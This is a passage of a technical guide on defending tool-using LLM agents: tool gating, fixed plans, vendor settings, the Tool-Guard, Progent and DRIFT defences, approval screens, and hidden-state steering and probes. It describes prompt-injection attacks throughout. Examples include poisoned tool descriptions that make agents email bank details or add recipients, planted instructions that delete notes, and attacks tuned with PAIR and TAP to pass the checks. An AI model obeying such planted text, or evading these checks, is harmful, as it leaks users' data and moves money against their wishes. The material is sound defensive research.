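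The researchers also ran seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Under attack, every model called the risky tool in 25% of trials when the host showed the next tools on the shortest route, and in none with gating. Gating used about 17% more tokens. The 25% rate reveals little about the models, because the researchers had built a risky shortcut into 25% of the 80 tasks and forced the models to call a tool wherever the service supported it. The zero rate with gating was also nearly guaranteed, because a model can't call a tool that the host withholds. The experiment mainly shows that the host can withhold risky tools without stopping the tasks in this benchmark.

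When the researchers let planted text set the authorisation facts, attacks again succeeded 25% of the time. Some of the benchmark's gates also look permissive. Reading a file is enough to approve deleting it, and reading an email can confirm the recipient of a reply. Iyer and Babu specify that the authorisation facts come from verified metadata or a user's action, not from the text of the email or file. Still, a company would do better to have a person approve deletions.

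The study doesn't test hostile descriptions, because it assumes that attackers can't change the tools' records. If a company used a model to draft the records from providers' descriptions, a false description could lead the model to class a dangerous tool as low risk, and the gate would never apply to it. The gate also doesn't check arguments, so `submit_expense` could go through with the wrong amount. Iyer and Babu haven't yet tested the method on a benchmark that someone else built.

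### Fixing the plan before reading anything

An ordinary agent decides what to do next after reading the last tool's output, so hostile text in that output can redirect it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends having a model write the whole plan first and keeping it fixed while the agent reads outside data. In a version described in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a monitor checks every call against the plan, including read-only calls. For the expense report, the plan would contain the five calls in the table, and the monitor would block a `send_email` call prompted by a receipt.

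This design protects against text that arrives after planning, but not against tool descriptions, which the planner reads beforehand. In *PlanGuard* (2026), for example, the planner sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. If those definitions include the converter's false rule when an employee asks for a payment, the planner may add the email with the bank details to the plan. The monitor would then let the email through because it is a planned step. The company should give the planner only reviewed definitions, and preferably only those on the list for the task.

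A fixed plan also leaves the values in the tool calls open to attack. A receipt can't add a step to the plan, but it can contain a false amount that the agent copies into the report. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* counts corrupting such a value as a successful attack.

### When the set is too narrow

Suppose the hotel in Lisbon emailed its bill and the employee never saved it to the shared files. `search_files` finds the taxi and restaurant receipts but not the hotel's. Because `search_mail` isn't among the five tools for expense reports, the agent can't find the bill. It may stop and ask, or it may submit a report that is several hundred euros short. The employee might approve the draft without noticing.

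With a fixed allowlist or a task list written by the company, the solution is to add `search_mail`. This tool only reads mail, but it exposes the agent to text from anyone who can email the employee. That risk is easier to accept when `send_email` and `pay_invoice` stay unavailable.

Causal gating won't consider `search_mail` for finding a receipt unless someone has recorded that it can do this, and a fixed plan will include it only if the planner foresaw the problem. *ActGuard* (2026) argues that a complete plan is hard to predict because later steps depend on results the agent hasn't seen yet. Its agent predicts only which tools would be plausible at the next step, and a call to any other tool is inspected more closely instead of being blocked automatically. This is more flexible than a fixed plan but doesn't guarantee that an unexpected tool won't run.

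A host could also let the planner revise the plan using only facts an attacker can't write. For example, the fact that a search found two files is fairly safe to use, but a sentence from one of those files is not.

Before turning on these limits, the company can replay past requests and count how many fail because the limits hid a tool the agent needed. Iyer and Babu call this the over-block rate. The replay should include unusual requests, since the people who write the lists will already have thought of the common ones.

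### What the vendors' settings enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer settings that sound like these controls, but some do much less than their names suggest.

| Setting | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, `allowed_tools` | Which tools the model may call | The other tools' definitions stay in the request |
| OpenAI, a deferred function | The argument schema, until the model loads it | The model sees the name and description from the start |
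| Anthropic, `defer_loading` | The whole definition, until a search returns it | The model can search for any deferred tool |
| Anthropic's MCP connector, `enabled: false` | Whether a server's tool is available | A misspelt tool name causes no error |
| Claude Agent SDK, `allowed_tools` | Nothing, since it only approves calls in advance | Unlisted tools remain available |
| Claude Agent SDK, `disallowed_tools` | Calls that match the rule | Another tool may have the same effect |

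The two settings called `allowed_tools` do different things. OpenAI's restricts the model to a subset of the tools in the request. It is meant to let developers save money through caching by keeping the full list unchanged. The model therefore still receives every description, and a poisoned description of a tool outside the subset can influence calls to the permitted tools. To keep a description from the model, the developer has to leave the tool out of the request.

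In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, `allowed_tools` lists pre-approved calls. If a developer lists only `Read` but turns on the mode that bypasses permission checks, the agent can still edit files and run commands. A rule in `disallowed_tools` blocks matching calls even in that mode. For a locked-down agent, Anthropic suggests combining `allowed_tools` with the `dontAsk` mode, which refuses most calls that would otherwise need approval. Some calls that never need approval, such as file reads in the working folder, still run.

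Blocking one tool may not block the action. In Anthropic's example, a rule against editing files in a `secrets` folder stops Claude's file tools and recognised shell commands, but a script that Claude runs can still write there. Preventing that requires a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

Developers can also force the model to call a tool. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Define tools* listed the same options for forcing calls as OpenAI. Forcing `search_files` at the first step of the expense report would leave the model no other choice. Requiring a call without naming the tool is riskier, because a model with no suitable tool must still pick one. Neither kind of forcing works with extended thinking on Anthropic's models, and neither works at all on Claude Mythos Preview. A host that depends on forced calls may therefore need to be redesigned when its model changes.

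On-demand tool search isn't an access control. In Anthropic's version, the model can raise the limit on search results from the default of five to 10,000, which is also the largest number of deferred tools that a request may contain. With OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model still reads the description of a function deferred on its own at the start, but if the function belongs to a deferred group or MCP server, the model at first reads only the description of the group or server. OpenAI also lets the developer's own program run the search and return the results, which is a convenient place to apply a task list or a gate. The model can call a loaded tool in later turns unless the developer removes it.

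Anthropic's *MCP connector*, which links Claude directly to MCP servers, enables every tool by default. A developer can turn off individual tools, or turn off everything and enable a few. The second approach is safer because servers can add tools at any time, and new ones would otherwise be available immediately. Misspelling a tool's name is also less dangerous with this approach, because the mistake leaves a useful tool off, which someone will soon notice, instead of leaving a dangerous one on.

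A test feature from September 2026 also lets the connector pin a server's tool list, so Claude gets the stored names, descriptions and schemas even if the server has changed them. But the connector makes the tool calls itself, and the reply that reaches the company's program already contains the results. The company's own code therefore can't block a call before it runs, so the company has to rely on the connector's settings and the permissions of the token it supplies.

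Limiting which tools are available at each step is less effective if employees can add any tools they like. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, anyone running the coding agent Claude Code can connect any MCP server by default. Administrators can restrict this with lists of permitted or forbidden servers.

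## Checking a chosen call before it runs

Limiting the available tools doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permitted one. If `pay_invoice` is available during a payment task, the model can still write a call with the wrong payee. But the call is only text until the host runs it, so the host can check it first.

Suppose the model is paying Harlow Print, and the converter's false rule leads it to write a `send_email` call that would send the supplier's bank details to an outside address.

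| What the host can check | What it would find here |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool serves the request | The employee asked for a payment and a calendar entry, and neither needs an email |
| Where each argument came from | The bank details came from `get_payee`, but the address appears in neither the request nor any tool's output |
| Whether a written policy allows the call | A rule that limits email to known contacts would block it |

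Surapani and colleagues argue that the host should decide whether to allow a call at the moment it is made, when the host can consider both whose authority the agent is using and what content prompted the action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted sources, so permission to use a tool isn't enough.

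Some hosts run these checks in ordinary code, and others use a second model. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) divides existing defences into those that validate arguments, those that track where data may go, and those that use a model to compare each call with the user's intent.

### Tool-Guard's two lists

Shi, Wang and colleagues designed Tool-Guard to stop one tool's description from steering the use of another. The host keeps two lists of tools. The Influenced list starts empty, and the Others list starts with every tool. Each step then goes as follows:

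1. The host queries the planning model twice. Both queries contain the request and the progress so far, but each contains the descriptions from only one list. The model may answer that no tool on the list is suitable.
2. The host selects one of the two proposed calls.
3. A model checks whether the tool fits the task and whether the arguments have a known source.
4. If the call passes both checks, the host runs it. Otherwise, the host moves the tool to the Influenced list and plans the step again.

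With $D_I$ and $D_O$ for the descriptions on the Influenced and Others lists, the two proposals are

$$a^{I}\sim\pi(m_t,D_I),\qquad a^{O}\sim\pi(m_t,D_O)$$

and the selection rule is

$$\tilde a=\begin{cases}a^{I} & \text{if only } a^{I} \text{ is a tool call}\\ a^{O} & \text{if only } a^{O} \text{ is a tool call}\\ a^{I}\text{ or }a^{O} & \text{if both are, by a fixed rule or at random}\\ \text{stop} & \text{if neither is}\end{cases}$$

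Tool-Guard doesn't treat a tool on the Influenced list as malicious, because the tool may be harmless and the model may have called it due to an instruction in another tool's description. Planning with the tool separately keeps that description from influencing the model, and the agent can still use the tool if the task needs it. The host allows three attempts at the same call and can return a tool to the Others list after several later calls have passed.

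In the alignment check, the model receives the request, the steps already approved, and the chosen tool's name and description. It judges whether the tool could help with the task, directly or by gathering information. In the suspicion check, the model also receives earlier results and the call's arguments, and it looks for recipients, account numbers or other values with no clear source.

### A bank transfer with an extra email

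Shi and colleagues illustrate the attack with a user who wants to move $5,000 from account A to account B. The agent has tools to verify the user, transfer money, send email and back up account information. An attacker has added a sentence to the backup tool's description, telling the agent to email the account information to an outside address before any transfer. Tool-Guard should then work like this:

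| Round | Influenced list | Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Verify the user | Passes, and the host runs it |
| 2 | Empty | Email the account information to the outside address | Fails, because the address has no source. The email tool moves to the Influenced list |
| 3 | Email tool | Transfer $5,000 from A to B | Passes, and the host runs it |

In round 3, the query with the email tool contains no instruction to send anything, so the model should answer that no tool is suitable. The query with the other tools still contains the false rule but includes no tool that can send an email. If the false rule instead changed the recipient of the transfer, the suspicion check would have to catch that, and the transfer tool would move to the Influenced list.

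The separation ends if the backup tool later also fails a check, because it then joins the email tool on the Influenced list, and its description can steer the email tool again. With MCP, the host can move whole servers between the lists, which at least separates tools from different providers at first.

The planning prompt printed in the paper also differs from this design because it puts both lists into a single query and instructs the model to choose from one of them. The model would still read the false rule beside the email tool. The paper doesn't specify which version produced the results. A company that builds this defence should send two separate queries.

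### Results and costs

The researchers tested Tool-Guard against the poisoned descriptions from their AgentDojo experiment. Each cell gives the result without the defence, then with it.

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% / 1% | 65% / 68% | 60% / 59% |
| GPT-4o | 43% / 2% | 76% / 72% | 55% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% / 1% | 69% / 78% | 58% / 51% |
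| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% / 0% | 61% / 63% | 28% / 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% / 1% | 69% / 69% | 72% / 67% |

With the defence, the attack succeeded in at most 2 of the 97 tasks on any model. When the researchers repeated the test five times on three of the models, its average success rate stayed below 2%. Task completion varied by several points between runs, so most of the small differences in the table mean little.

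An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from finishing its task may still succeed. With Tool-Guard on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78% of tasks without an attack and 51% under attack. In the Slack tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 62% to zero.

The researchers also tested Tool-Guard with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, on ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten scenarios and more than 400 tools. They report negligible attack success here too, with little loss of completed tasks on most models, but they give these results only as a chart.

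On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, Tool-Guard used 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent when there was no attack, and 1.39 times as many during one. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long on average, and a banking task went from 4 seconds to 15. That delay is acceptable for an invoice, but might annoy an employee searching for a file.

A test on GPT-4o shows what each part contributes:

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
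|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 2% | 56% | 27% |
| Checks, with flagged tools hidden | 3% | 63% | 41% |
| Checks and two lists | 2% | 72% | 59% |

The checks stop the attacks, and the lists mostly let the agent continue its work afterwards. The design's security therefore depends on how well a model judges each call.

### Attacks adapted to the checks

Shi and colleagues also wrote descriptions meant to pass the checks. In some, they claimed that the malicious step was part of the user's task, and in others that the attacker's account number was a legitimate system identifier. They also used PAIR and TAP, two automated methods that repeatedly rewrite an attack to find a version that works.

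| Change to the poisoned description | Attack success without Tool-Guard | With Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claims the step fits the task | 9.3% | 0% |
| Claims the account number is legitimate | 9.3% | 0% |
| Both claims | 6.2% | 0% |
| Tuned with PAIR | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Tuned with TAP | 13.4% | 0% |

These results are encouraging, but the test used GPT-4o mini, which rarely followed the attack even without a defence. PAIR succeeded in only 15 of the 97 tasks without Tool-Guard and in 2 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the original attack worked in half the tasks, would have been a harder test of the checks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* cites a study in which adapted attacks broke eight defences against prompt injection, with a success rate above 50% against each.

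The attacker's values were also easy to recognise. In the printed example, a poisoned description directs money to account "EVIL123456789". The suspicion prompt tells the model to look for "attacker-like patterns" and to accept the arguments unless they contain clear signs of an attack. A real attacker would use an ordinary account number. Attack success stayed near zero when the researchers reversed the default answers on GPT-4o mini, but that doesn't show how the checks handle less obvious values.

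### What the checks can miss

Shi and colleagues argue that poisoned descriptions have little chance to influence the checks because the checks exclude them. However, the alignment prompt includes the chosen tool's description. This is harmless when the poisoned text belongs to the converter and the chosen tool is `send_email`, but when the chosen tool is the hostile one, the alignment check relies partly on text written by that tool's provider.

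Suppose an agent selects a hostile payment tool because of its well-tuned description. The employee wants to pay an invoice, and the tool pays invoices, so the call passes the alignment check. The payee and amount come from earlier results, so the call also passes the suspicion check. The tool's server then receives the payment details and can keep a copy.

A false value from an outside document can also pass the check. Under the suspicion prompt, an account number or recipient is not suspicious if it appears in an earlier result. An account number from a forged invoice would meet that condition.

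| Threat | Protection from Tool-Guard |
|---|---|
| A description adds a step with an invented recipient | Good in the tests |
| A description changes an argument in a requested call | Depends on the suspicion check noticing that the value has no source |
| An invoice or email contains a false account number | Little, because the value comes from an earlier result |
| A hostile tool suits the request | Little, because the call can pass both checks |
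| A tool misuses data that it legitimately receives | None, because this happens after the call |

The model can also reject good calls. One task that failed under GPT-4o was to summarise an article Bob had posted and send the summary to Alice. The researchers think the task looked too much like the attacker's goal of posting messages to a leak channel.

Models struggle to check the arguments in tool calls even without an attacker. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of these arguments. On a benchmark with long tool outputs, the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of each output. They accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source was in the text they couldn't see than when the value was visible.

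In a controlled test, the researchers hid the correct value past the cut and left a wrong one in view. They measured the chance that a judge would score a random correct value above a random wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. That chance fell from 92–100% with the source in view to 40–49% with it hidden. If the reply from `get_payee` is long enough to be cut, such a judge could reject Harlow Print's real account number and prefer another supplier's.

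Ma and colleagues raised the score in the same test to between 98% and 99.6% by using a separate model to help the judge. This model reads the full history without seeing the proposed value, then writes down the expected value and its source for the judge. However, the wrong values in these tests were ordinary errors, and a model that reads the full history will also read any forged invoice in it.

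Ordinary code can do much of the work of tracing an argument to its source. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), a program first looks for an exact match between the argument and something the user typed or a trusted constant. It then searches earlier tool outputs, and then checks whether the argument is a clear transformation of a known value. If an argument carries authority and its source is still unclear, the program gives it low trust. It queries a model only for the remaining cases. Because each value keeps the trust level of its source, a policy can treat an account number from the payment firm's records differently from one in an emailed PDF.

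### Progent's rules

A written policy makes the final decision predictable. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks every call against rules about tool names and arguments. For the Harlow Print request, a policy might contain these rules, where the payee ID and the amount are invented:

```
allow  get_payee    when name == "Harlow Print"
allow  pay_invoice  when payee_id == "HP-204" and amount <= 1240
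forbid send_email
```

Progent applies a tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, a blocked call returns an error to the agent, which can then try something else. Progent can instead be set to end the task or ask the user. It checks calls with code, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

People can write permanent rules for all tasks, such as a ban on payments to new suppliers. A model writes the rules for each task from the request and the definitions of the available tools, and can revise them as the agent learns more. In this example, the agent learns the amount only after `read_file` returns the invoice.

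Since that file may contain hostile text, Progent splits the revision in two. A model first decides whether the call just made could require new rules, without seeing its result. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy $P'$. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, then compares the calls that the old and new policies allow:

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked, and Progent adopts it automatically. Limiting `pay_invoice` to €1,240 is such a change. Allowing `send_email` would widen the policy, so a person must approve it or a setting the company chose in advance must allow it.

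With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Progent approved every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. With no revisions, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every wider one, the rate was zero. Only 6% of the revisions needed approval, so a careful company could have someone review those.

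The remaining successful attacks on ASB mostly used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of these attacks. Shi, He and colleagues exclude preference manipulation from the attacks Progent is meant to stop, because the attacker's tool is one that a policy would reasonably allow.

### DRIFT's plan and its exceptions

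*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a plan with a set of exceptions. Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes the shortest sequence of calls for the request and a checklist for each call's arguments. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist blocks a booking from London to New York, even if the agent uses the planned tool.

When the agent departs from the planned sequence of tool calls, DRIFT uses a model to classify the unexpected tool as one that only reads data, one that changes data, or one that interacts with outsiders. DRIFT approves tools that only read data. For the other two classes, a model judges whether the new sequence still serves the user's request, and DRIFT asks the user if it doesn't. Before the agent reads a tool's output, another model removes any instructions that conflict with the user's request.

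Li, Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini and attacks in tool outputs:

| Parts in use | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.6% |
| Fixed plan | 2.1% | 43.2% |
| Plan with exceptions | 5.4% | 58.5% |
| Plan with exceptions, and cleaned outputs | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The exceptions recovered most of the lost tasks but let more attacks through, and cleaning the outputs then stopped most of those attacks. In these tests, DRIFT counted every question to the user as a refusal, whereas a real user might have approved some of those calls, both useful and harmful. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, every tested defence either let through many attacks or blocked much of the legitimate work.

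### When hostile text reaches the policy writer

Progent and DRIFT did much worse against poisoned descriptions in the experiment by Shi, Wang and colleagues, who added text to mislead the models that write the two systems' policies. Like the planners described earlier, those models read the tool descriptions before the first call. The converter's false rule that every payment needs a verification email could therefore lead Progent's model to allow `send_email` in the first policy. The solver wouldn't catch the mistake, because it only compares later policies with earlier ones, so code would reliably enforce the bad rule.

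DRIFT's exceptions have a similar weakness. The model that sorts tools into classes reads each function's description, so a provider could get a tool approved outside the plan by describing it as "read-only". Even a tool that really is read-only can leak data, since a search sends its terms to the provider's server.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related concern that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its rules. The solver now catches such changes, but this protects the company only if the approver refuses the bad ones. Progent's guarantee also depends on correct policies, and people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

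For the office assistant, the policy-writing model should read only tool descriptions that the company has reviewed and stored, and the company should assign the read-only labels itself. A person should write the permanent rules for payments and outgoing email. A poisoned description could then still mislead the agent, but it would not change the rules that apply to the agent's calls.

### Hosts and servers that leave confirmation to each other

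A person can also approve each risky call. With MCP, the host can prompt the user before it forwards a call, or the server can prompt the user through the host, using a feature named elicitation. Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and the server can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that MCP servers and the hosts that call them often leave confirmation to each other. They studied 1,000 server repositories from the official MCP registry and 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Models labelled the tools, and two people who checked 60 of them agreed with the models' label for the type of confirmation in 58 cases.

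An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation on the server. Another 9% had a weak confirmation that the model could supply itself, for instance by setting `confirm=true`. By default, 16 of the 25 host applications and all 16 developer kits also had no approval step (32 of 41 in total).

In live tests with four kits, a user asked the agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained an instruction to delete another. Across five inexpensive models, the agents deleted the second note in 479 of 1,200 runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did. When the server required a confirmation flag that the hostile text didn't mention, the models still set it in 127 of 169 attempts, so a flag that the model can set doesn't replace confirmation by a person.

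Yao and colleagues then paired the destructive tools in their sample with the 25 applications and calculated what different defaults would do. The last column covers tools that their program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive.

| Default | Destructive tool runs without enforced approval | Server refuses | User has to approve a non-destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current settings | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
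| Every host supports elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Hosts ask unless the tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Changing the hosts' defaults closes most of the gap, but users would see many more approval requests. The 5.4% figure also depends on servers labeling their tools honestly. For the office assistant, the company should turn on approval in the host and decide itself which tools need it.

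### What the approval screen must show

An approval request has to describe the call that will run. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) says that trusted code should build the approval screen from the exact call and show the agent's own explanation only in a box marked as untrusted. It also says that each approval should expire, work once and apply only to that call. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system stores the tool's name and arguments when it requests approval, then resumes from that copy, so the arguments can't change while the approver decides.

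If the approval screen differs from the call in any way, the person has approved something other than what the host will run. If the screen also shows a tool's description, it should show the exact text the model read, since a shortened version could hide the instruction that led to the call.

The screen needs some context as well. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most deployed agents that ask for approval ask about single commands or calls. But reading a supplier's bank details and sending an email can each be acceptable while the combination is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore recommends restating the user's intent and showing the combined consequence of the steps, with claims that the user can check. For the email in the Harlow Print case, the screen could look like this:

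| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Your request | Pay Harlow Print's March invoice and put the payment date in my calendar |
| Action | Send an email from the company's account |
| Recipient | An outside address that appears in neither your request nor any earlier result |
| Data leaving the company | Harlow Print's bank details, from `get_payee` |
| Agent's explanation (unverified) | "Required check before payment" |

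An employee who isn't told where the email's recipient came from might accept the agent's explanation. Shaikh and Montaruli point out, for example, that a confirmation setting in the Agno framework covers the action but not the tool description that led to it. An employee who rejects the email should also be able to report it, so that someone looks for the tool whose description contained the request.

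A hostile payment tool is harder to catch on the screen because the payee and the amount would be correct, so the screen should also name the tool's provider and show whether the company has approved it. An approval step only helps if people read the requests. Yao and colleagues checked whether a host asks for approval, not whether users read the requests, and Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated approvers and language models instead of people. Employees will have more reason to read the requests if the office assistant sends fewer of them, asking only about payments, expense reports and emails to new addresses.

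## Reading and changing the choice inside the model

A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can inspect the model's internal calculations as well as its output. Before the model writes a tool call, these calculations contain signs of which tool it will choose, and changing them can change the choice. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually sees only text and sometimes probabilities, so it can't use most of these methods on that model.

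### Hidden states and tool vectors

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's hidden state to score every possible next token. A steering vector is a list of the same length that someone adds to a hidden state while the model runs, to change what it writes without altering its parameters.

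Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, built such vectors for individual tools. For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it and recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the tool's name. The average over the $n$ requests is the tool vector:

$$\bar h_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_i^{(j)}$$

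To predict the tool for a new request, they compare its hidden state with every tool vector by cosine similarity and take the closest. To move the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add a scaled difference of the two vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha\,(\bar h_b-\bar h_a)$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the vectors for `search_files` and `create_event` were (3, 1) and (1, 3). With $\alpha=0.7$, the value used in most of the tests, steering from `search_files` to `create_event` would add 0.7 × [(1, 3) − (3, 1)] = (−1.4, 1.4).

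| | Hidden state | Similarity to `search_files` | Similarity to `create_event` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (2.8, 1.2) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| After steering | (1.4, 2.6) | 0.73 | 0.99 |

In real models, the similarities change smoothly as $\alpha$ grows, but the call switches from one tool to the other at a single point.

### How often steering switches the call

The main test used 15 invented tools, which make 210 ordered pairs, and requests that had not been used to build the vectors. Without steering, the models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the choice in at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

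| Test | Models | Calls switched to the target tool |
|---|---|---|
| 15 invented tools | 8, with 4 to 27 billion parameters | 56–78% |
| 150 tools | 3 | 20–25% |
| Real tools, newly worded requests | 8 | 31–53% |
| Stored customer-service conversations | 3 | 31–43% |

Most of the target tools didn't suit the request, so these figures measure control over the tool's name and don't show that steering improves the choice. In 20 simulated airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the tool each model chose with the one predicted from its hidden state. Success rates changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

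An insider who controls the server that runs the model could also use the method to redirect calls without leaving any sign in the reply. The host still receives the redirected call as text, so the usual checks before execution apply.

### Why the first word matters

Steering at the last layer changes only the scores for the next token, because no layers remain to use the edited state. The model still computes the following tokens from the original prompt. If the office assistant is about to call `search_mail`, steering it towards `search_files` raises the score of "search", which it was going to write anyway. It then completes the name as `search_mail`.

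Four of the 15 invented tools had names starting with "get", which limits how many pairs last-layer steering can switch. It can't switch between two of those four, which rules out $4\times3=12$ pairs. From each of the other 11 tools it can reach at most one of the four, which rules out another $11\times3=33$. That leaves

$$210-12-33=165$$

The three strongest models switched 161 to 163 of these 165. The same limit explains most of the drop with 150 tools, where at least 90% of the failures began with the target's first word and ended in another tool's name. Writing the first token of the target's name for the model is simpler than steering at the last layer and switched more pairs, so a host gains nothing from steering there.

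The middle layers give better evidence about how the model chooses. Wu and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of three models, the steering vector switched more calls than a vector that only raises the score of the target's name. When they removed the part of the steering vector that raises the scores of tool names, 92% to 100% of the switches remained in the middle layers, but at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched at the last layer. The model therefore makes part of its choice before it scores any names. However, steering in the middle layers was less reliable overall, and at the usual strength it couldn't separate the four "get" tools either.

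It is less clear what the tool vectors capture. They may largely reflect the request's topic, because a separate text encoder that saw only the request predicted the right tool about as well as the hidden state did. To check, the researchers shuffled the tool list and looked at cases where the model's answer changed. On Gemma 3 4B, the prediction from the last layer matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. On Qwen 3 4B, it matched each answer 76 times. A hostile description changes the tool list but not the request, so a prediction that mostly follows the request could miss the description's effect.

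### Warnings of a wrong call

A model is more likely to choose the wrong tool when its hidden state is about equally close to two tool vectors. Wu and colleagues tested how well the gap between the two degrees of closeness predicts errors. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79 across three models.

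That result is weaker than it looks. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Predicting errors only from whether a list is of that kind gives an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap scored 0.51 to 0.63, close to guessing. Comparing the model's probabilities for the full tool names scored 0.84 to 0.89, but took more than twice as long as reading the prompt.

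A probe can do better. It is a small classifier trained on hidden states from calls labelled right or wrong. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested probes on 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the written call, before the tool runs. Most scored above 0.80, and they worked best on large models and in the middle to late layers. Many also scored above 0.75 on kinds of error that were not in their training data. An earlier probe by Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, was 86% accurate on its best model. Running that model several times and comparing the calls was 95% accurate but took more compute.

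None of these tests included an attacker. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary AgentDojo runs and then tested them under attack. They compared the probes with entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about each token of the call and requires only its output probabilities. Each cell gives the probe's AUROC, then entropy's.

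| Model | No attack | Tool poisoning | Overriding system instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.76 |

Entropy scored higher than the probe in every cell, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last one. In that cell, the probe did worse than guessing because it tended to rank right calls as riskier than wrong ones. A company should therefore try entropy first, since it is the simpler measure.

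### Changing how often the agent calls tools

Steering can also change whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) scored a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to begin a tool call. They averaged the hidden states separately for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector makes tool calls more frequent, and subtracting it makes them rarer.

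Qwen3-4B normally called a tool for 7% of the test questions. Varying the steering strength moved that rate from 0% to 82%, and the same range of strengths moved the four other models' rates from 0% to 100%. The steering vector also suppressed calls to six tools not used to build it, including one for sending email.

The extra calls mostly went to suitable tools. At high steering strength, Qwen3-4B sent all its calls on factual questions to the search tool, 99% of those on maths questions to the calculator, and 90% of those on text and date problems to Python. Without steering, it had called tools only on the maths questions, so the other two groups have no unsteered choices to compare with. Gemma and gpt-oss rarely picked Python at any strength.

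On questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% with no searches to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question, or about four searches for each additional correct answer. The other models' accuracy rose from 18–34% to 44–52%. The questions came from the least-known tenth of the dataset, where searching helps most, so gains should be smaller on ordinary questions.

This lets a company trade cost against accuracy, within limits. Steering too hard produced malformed calls and names of tools that don't exist. Raising the rate is also riskier for tools that make payments or send messages than for a search tool. Changing the rate doesn't protect against a hostile tool either. If the tool's well-tuned wording gets it 80% of all payment calls, it will still get 80% when the number of calls is halved.

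### When a changed decision is a repair

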